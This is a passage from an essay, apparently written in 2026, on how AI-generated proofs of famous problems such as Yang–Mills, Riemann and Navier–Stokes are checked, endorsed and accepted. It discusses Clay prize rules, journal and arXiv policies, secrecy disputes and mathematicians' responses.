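The committee's stronger tests count in OpenAI's favour here, and so does the fact that Jaffe, who helped write the exclusion, was one of the five who said they were satisfied. But in its fourth statement, the committee said only that the theory passed tests for being Yang–Mills theory. It didn't discuss the exclusion or say that the result meets the prize conditions. Until the Clay Mathematics Institute or a broader group of specialists decides, it is safer to describe OpenAI's result as a construction of Yang–Mills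 theory than as half a solution to the prize problem.

Witten guesses that the other half, the mass gap, is "pretty far off". The model could build on Balaban's work, but Witten knows of nothing comparable for the mass gap.

### The claim about the Standard Model

OpenAI's broader physics claims have much more serious problems. The 1,147 pages cover QCD and a theory with SU(5) symmetry as well as pure Yang–Mills theory. The SU(5) theory appears to be what OpenAI meant by a completion of the Standard Model.

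Woit calls that description "simply fraudulent", because the theory has no Higgs field. In the Standard Model, the Higgs field gives particles such as the electron their masses and makes the weak force behave differently from electromagnetism. A theory that completes the Standard Model should reproduce it at the energies people have tested, and Woit sees nothing in the SU(5) construction that could do this. By his account, the theory fails the test of known limits, and a physicist can see that without reading the proof. Readers can't tell from the manuscript whether anyone intended to deceive.

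On QCD, Woit objects that the text does not address the physics people care about, such as why quarks never appear alone or why particles called pions are so light. A proof that QCD exists could be valuable without explaining either, but it would not confirm anything that physicists want to know about protons and neutrons. Woit describes the committee's assessments of both parts as highly incomplete.

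### The complaint about secrecy

For a month, people outside OpenAI and the committee could read the claim but not the full argument. The committee had said that before releasing the proof it "would like to be convinced that it is correct". According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October objected that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and risks creating an illusion of progress. AGMAI, the group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results, called for the immediate release of the details.

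The pressure had some effect. On 5 November, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* ("Under pressure from mathematicians, the physicists charged with checking the secret proof") that the committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week but would withhold the 1,147 pages. Woit thought that withholding the text made no sense once the code was public. He wrote that within hours other groups had started using AI agents to produce similar explanations from the code and were publishing them.

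In the fourth statement, Douglas and his colleagues took responsibility for withholding the material and defended the decision. OpenAI had approached them with an unexpected claim, and they thought they should check it before passing it on, as they would for anyone else. In that time they found two problems, the weak test theorem and a failure to credit earlier work properly. They would have preferred a short, fixed delay, and pointed out that the preprint server arXiv also holds papers for a few days while moderators look at them.

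A commenter on Woit's blog answered that arXiv doesn't advertise the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers while withholding the papers. This is the stronger argument. A short delay can prevent a misleading claim from spreading, but OpenAI had already announced its claim, so the delay mainly kept other experts from examining it. With the files, they could have pointed out the missing Higgs field in October. If a committee wants time to check a result, the company should wait to announce it too.

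The committee conceded part of this. It said the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and proposed that a professional society organise a discussion. Until then it won't delay releases. On 25 November it published all the remaining material as received, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about.

Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman have taken a more open approach to the same problem by publicly posting a manuscript of about a thousand pages on Yang–Mills theory in three dimensions. They also say they have an existence proof for four dimensions, but Woit reports that it runs to tens of thousands of unchecked pages. Posting the three-dimensional manuscript lets other people look for mistakes, although few are likely to have time to check something that long.

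## Who must vouch for a result before it is accepted

No single body decides when a theorem or a physics result counts as established. The committee that held back OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof couldn't stop anyone from believing or ignoring the claim. Prize-givers, preprint servers and journals have rules about what they will reward or publish, and the rules for the million-dollar Millennium Prizes are the strictest.

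### The Clay Institute's conditions

The rules in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) date from 26 September 2018. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, a page on its website, still gave them as current in late November 2026, after the Riemann announcement. The institute may award a prize only if a solution meets four conditions:

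1. A "Qualifying Outlet" has published it, which normally means a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. The solution has achieved general acceptance in the global mathematics community.
4. It answers the questions in the problem's official description.

The institute alone judges whether a solution meets the last two. As signs of acceptance, it can consider independent researchers' publications about the solution, conferences that have discussed it and awards it has won. The institute decides only after this whether to appoint its own committee of at least three members, two of them experts in the area.

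These rules don't mention AI, computers or formal proofs. Alpöge posted his Riemann proof on his own website, so the two-year wait hasn't started. If a journal published a proof in June 2027, he could not receive the prize before June 2029. The rules don't require formal verification, although International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that any award will come only after it is complete. A successful Lean check doesn't shorten the wait.

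The prize requires a complete solution. OpenAI's Yang–Mills result leaves out the mass gap, so it can't win the prize by itself, even if Woit's objection to it fails.

Refereeing is the harder question. A journal qualifies only if its process ensures, in the institute's opinion, that appropriate experts in the field have reviewed and verified the paper. Nobody could do this in the usual way for 17 million lines of Lean, so the institute would have to decide whether reading the statement and running several checkers amounts to verification. It can relax the conditions on the journal if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. The institute still awarded him the prize in 2010, after other mathematicians had written out the argument in full.

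The rules allow a prize to go to one solver or several. The institute also considers whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and can include their author in the award. This could help Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose technique underlies the Navier–Stokes result, but it doesn't settle what to do when much of the insight came from a model. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and said "we haven't decided", according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

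### arXiv and the journals

The preprint server arXiv asks many newcomers to find an established author in their field to endorse them. Endorsers confirm only that the paper suits the subject area, and arXiv tells them they needn't verify the work. They therefore vouch for none of the four things that matter in judging a proof. In January 2023 arXiv added that authors take full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they produced them, and must not list an AI tool as an author.

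*Nature* and its sister journals ruled out AI authors in the same month. In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, gave the usual reason, which is that a tool can't take responsibility for the work.

*Annals of Mathematics* adopted the best-known journal policy on computer-assisted proofs around the time of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Under this policy, referees use traditional methods to check the human part of a proof, which reduces the problem to a calculation. They needn't read the program line by line, but they examine what the authors did to prevent errors. The *Annals* published Hales's proof in 2005, nine years before he had a complete formal proof.

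That policy suits the four-colour theorem much better than an AI-generated proof, because Appel and Haken explained in prose why their case check was enough. The Riemann proof has hardly any human part for a referee to read in the traditional way, and the argument is in the long part that nobody reads.

### Errors that people can catch

Most of these rules exist because proofs contain mistakes. That is still a good reason to have people check informal proofs, since expert readers are the best protection available. Once several independent programs have checked a formal proof, a person reading it line by line would add very little, but people are useful for checking that the formal statement matches the intended result.

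By Buzzard's count of OpenAI's October results, anyone who assumed that Lean had verified a paper's main theorem because the paper came with Lean code would have been wrong about 13 per cent of the time. Reading the 290 formal statements is a feasible way to find these cases, whereas reading all the proofs would be very slow. The Yang–Mills committee found a similar problem when it judged OpenAI's original test theorem too weak.

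Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told The Indian Express that a Lean proof is not "the final stamp of semantic correctness". She was referring to bugs in Lean's kernel and the difficulty of translating mathematics into code. Independent checkers help with the bugs but not with the translation.

### Responsibility

In *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the UK's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications asks who is responsible for errors in a proof by a company's model, and who gets the credit if the proof is right.

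Responsibility in mathematics is mostly informal. An author is expected to answer questions, correct mistakes and withdraw a paper that can't be repaired, and a careless one loses the trust of colleagues. Unlike a model, the people who publish its output have reputations to protect and can commit to answering questions later. OpenAI, for example, withdrew three of its October manuscripts and revised 14 others.

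The argument from responsibility shows that somebody should stand behind a result, but that person needn't understand it. Alpöge can take responsibility for posting the right files and for the theorem at the top of them, even if he can't yet explain every step.

An author's willingness to take responsibility is also not strong evidence that a proof is correct. Atiyah risked one of the best reputations in mathematics when he presented his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was not accepted. Responsibility also can't be what keeps a theorem accepted in the long run, since Appel and Haken have both died without any loss of trust in the four-colour theorem. An author's responsibility matters most in the first months or years, when readers are finding mistakes and need someone to fix them.

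### Choosing what to read

OpenAI released 372 groups of results in one day. Even if all of them were correct, mathematicians would still have to choose which to study, and a specialist's recommendation helps them choose.

Lean can do part of this job. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in the Superinteressante interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* ("A Brazilian behind the scenes of a revolution in mathematics") that when people write to Terence Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check the proof in Lean first. This saves Tao from reading wrong proofs, but he still has to decide which correct ones are worth reading.

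The Clay Institute can leave selection to the profession because, according to its rules, a plausible solution to a Millennium problem is "effectively unmissable". A lemma in the middle of OpenAI's list could easily be missed. Famous problems attract many volunteers, but a correct result that interests very few people may get none. Sundararajan objects that a company shouldn't flood mathematicians with unverified proofs and expect them to check them for free. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science expects the problem to get worse, and told The Indian Express that if a model working at the level of a Fields medallist cost $100 a month, "the journal economy will collapse".

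This seems a strong reason to want people to choose among results, and it will remain one however reliable the models become. But a theorem isn't doubtful just because it has been overlooked. A mathematician who needs an obscure result from the October release can check its formal statement and run the proof herself, even if nobody has recommended it.

### Understanding as an aim

Many mathematicians would object that all this treats proofs as certificates. The best-known statement of their view is the 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" by William Thurston, a Fields medallist. According to *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026), Thurston opens by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding, and rejects the more obvious question of how they prove theorems.

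Thurston thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct. He thought people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as to know that it was. This fits the complaints of Halmos and Stewart, though he underestimated the doubts about the part of the proof done by hand.

Thurston also described proving a series of theorems early in his career about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years most people had left the subject. His papers assumed a lot of background that he hadn't explained, and other mathematicians advised their students to stay away because he was "cleaning out" the field, though he didn't think he had exhausted it. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into giving people the tools to take part.

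Tao fears that AI will have the same effect on a much larger scale. In his lecture "Math 2.0" at Caltech on 9 October 2026, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surrounding landscape but aren't the destination. According to The Indian Express, he argued that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final solution, and that reaching it too quickly may prevent other ideas from emerging. He called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics.

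Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives a small example from his own childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, which says that the difference between two positive cubes is never a cube. He wrote down differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 | 216 |
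| Differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | 91 | |
| Differences again | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | | |
| And again | 6 | 6 | 6 | | | |

The last row is constant. He found that starting from nth powers always leads to a constant row of n!, which is 6 for cubes and 24 for fourth powers. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when a teacher later explained difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

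Gowers, a Fields medallist, rejects the idea that understanding is the one proper aim of mathematics. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that end, to those who solve problems mainly in order to understand. He thinks this variety has been good for the subject, and doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament.

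Thurston and Tao's argument is about what mathematicians should do with their time and what companies are doing to the subject. Even if they are entirely right, that is no reason to doubt a theorem that has passed a sound check. A mathematician could accept from such a check that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still think the work of understanding it had barely started.

### The case against waiting for people

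Some researchers think the demand for human endorsement is mostly habit. Their most convincing point is that a check by a proof assistant's kernel can be better evidence than an expert's endorsement. For example, a proof assistant settled whether the proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct after twelve referees could not. De Moura says that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built themselves. He concludes that the remaining distrust is largely about ethics, such as the companies' use of water and data.

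He is right about the validity of the formal proof, but because he created Lean, he may be inclined to see the rest as someone else's problem. The dispute over whether OpenAI answered the question most experts had in mind isn't about ethics, and no proof checker can resolve it.

A second objection is that a famous endorser may simply be trusting the laboratory. A more benign version of this happened in 1976, when Tutte's enthusiasm reassured people before he could have checked the details. Celebrated mathematicians have little time, and a company can make checking easier or harder by how much access it gives them. A famous name on a press release is weak evidence unless the endorser says what he read. A graduate student who reports having compiled the code and compared the definitions gives readers more evidence.

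Waiting for readers can also hold back correct results. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages, and no individual can absorb it all. He thinks building on formally verified machine proofs expands the mathematical toolkit. His employer makes AI models that produce proofs, but his description of how mathematicians use one another's theorems is accurate.

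The harm a delay does depends on what people are waiting for. Number theorists have for decades published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a cautious author loses very little by stating it as an assumption for another year. The Clay Institute's two-year wait delays only the prize money. Withholding the files, as happened with Yang–Mills, does much more harm.

### The Fields medallists' statement

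On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and of the mathematical community are "severely misaligned". Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) says the declaration grew out of a week of discussions among the signatories, who felt they had no time to consult more widely. The medallists ranged from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026 (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

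The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy fertile ground. They also worry about plagiarism, rushed announcements and results that appear faster than people can check them. They object mainly to the purpose and pace of the work, and this objection would apply even if every AI-generated proof were correct.

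Reactions to the declaration varied. In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but is dissatisfied with it. He points out that universities have long judged young mathematicians by their lists of papers, so it is odd to blame machines for becoming good at producing papers. He thinks 25 Fields medallists wasted a chance to demand changes in how their own institutions reward people. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* compares the medallists' fears to earlier worries about ball-point pens and calculators. The comparison is weak because calculators never took over the part of the work that mathematicians most wanted to do.

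The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated 2 June. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write it, says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that he worries about industry publicity distorting what mathematics is for. Jim Portegies of the Eindhoven University of Technology gave Scientific American an example of the secrecy that concerned people at the Leiden workshop. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

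### OpenAI's advisory group and the Royal Society meeting

OpenAI responded to the medallists on 21 September by setting up what it called an "independent mathematics advisory group" to help review and disseminate new results. One member is Martin Hairer of EPFL in Lausanne, who had signed the declaration ten days earlier. According to NPR, the company said the group would not advise it on "how to pace our internal progress on mathematics". The group therefore can't directly address the medallists' main concern, which was the pace.

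Within its limits, the group has acted independently. It hasn't endorsed the October manuscripts, and it later called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details, which OpenAI had left to the physicists' committee.

Many people at a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society in London on 29 October felt that the laboratories weren't keeping their promises to be more open. The main example of secrecy was the Yang–Mills proof, which OpenAI had announced three days earlier along with two other results. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in all directions. The other is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast an algorithm can solve certain problems. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI released the AI's output for both, so experts could start work on them at once. OpenAI had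 therefore shown with two of the three results that it could publish a claim and its evidence together.

### Who chose the endorsers

An endorsement is worth more if the person giving it was free to say no. Each of the main cases handled this differently:

| Endorsers | Who chose them | Reasons for trust or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Referees of the four-colour proof | The journal's editor, at Appel and Haken's request | Authors' university published the journal, but one referee was a rival |
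| Authors of the gluon paper | Themselves | Weil and Lupsasca work for OpenAI |
| Yang–Mills committee | OpenAI asked Gross, who recruited the other four | OpenAI controlled the material at first; Jaffe helped write the official problem |
| OpenAI's advisory group | OpenAI | Includes a signatory of the medallists' declaration |
| Checkers of the Riemann proof | Nobody; the files were public | Used Anthropic's tools for some of the work, but anyone could repeat it |

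There seems to be no public record of whether OpenAI paid the physicists or the advisory group. Readers should be able to find out, although payment needn't bias anyone and mathematicians already do too much of this work unpaid.

Mathematicians can have ties to AI companies other than payment. Gowers says that OpenAI has never paid him but has given him free use of its Pro models and early access to some models, usually a few days before release. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before he signed the declaration. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the risks of AI. Tao supported the letter but couldn't sign it because the organisers excluded people who had worked with the industry, as he explains in a note introducing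 *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026).

Applying the same rule to AI-generated proofs would exclude many of the people best able to check them. Disclosure like that in Gowers's paragraph is more realistic. Independence also matters less if the evidence is public, as it was for the Riemann proof from the first day but not for the Yang–Mills proof.

### What people vouched for in each case

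The claim that AI results are accepted only with human endorsement seems less plausible once "endorsement" is made specific. Each result therefore has a separate entry for the statement, the argument, the checking, and whether the result is new and worth having. The two older proofs are there for comparison.

| Result | Statement | Argument | Checking | New and worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|
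| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | Not in dispute | Mayer, for the part done by hand | Allaire, using his own computations | Not in dispute |
| Kepler conjecture, 1998 | Not in dispute | Twelve referees, with reservations | Nobody for the whole proof until 2014 | Not in dispute |
| Gluon amplitude | The paper's authors | The same people, by hand | The same people, using known physics | The same people, with different emphases |
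| Navier–Stokes | Experts accept that it matches the official text | Nobody for the whole paper | Lean users | New, but several experts say it teaches little so far |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Buzzard, in a rough count | Nobody for most of them | Nobody systematically by mid-November | Specialists, for a few |
| Yang–Mills existence | The five physicists, after setting stronger tests | Nobody for the whole text | The five physicists, relying on Lean | Witten called it a milestone |
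| Riemann hypothesis | Lean and number theory experts | Nobody | Sutherland, Rubinstein and the Lean and Mathlib communities | Bridson called the announcement historic |

Taken literally, the claim is false for the argument, because mathematicians accepted the Navier–Stokes and Riemann theorems although no named person had vouched for the whole reasoning behind either. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported in December that James Maynard believed no human yet fully understood the Riemann proof. The 2026 results depart further from the claim than the four-colour theorem did, because Mayer had at least worked through the part of that proof meant for people to read.

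It does better for the statement and the checking, which people had vouched for in both accepted theorems. Their approval wasn't always formal. A consensus formed on Navier–Stokes within two weeks without any organisation certifying the result, whereas a joint statement backed the Riemann proof within a day. Globes, citing the BBC, says researchers still have less confidence in the Navier–Stokes proof than in the Riemann one. The Riemann proof's clearer certification may partly explain this, and so may the quarrel over OpenAI's use of other people's work.

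These cases can't show that acceptance depends on endorsement, because famous results attract both. The October manuscripts would be a better test, because most are too obscure for a well-known mathematician to sign a statement about them. Suppose somebody runs Comparator and independent checkers on all the manuscripts with Lean code. If specialists then start using the theorems in their own papers after reading only the statements, ordinary results don't need a named endorser. If specialists don't use the theorems until a colleague has vouched for each one, they rely on endorsement for reasons beyond catching errors.
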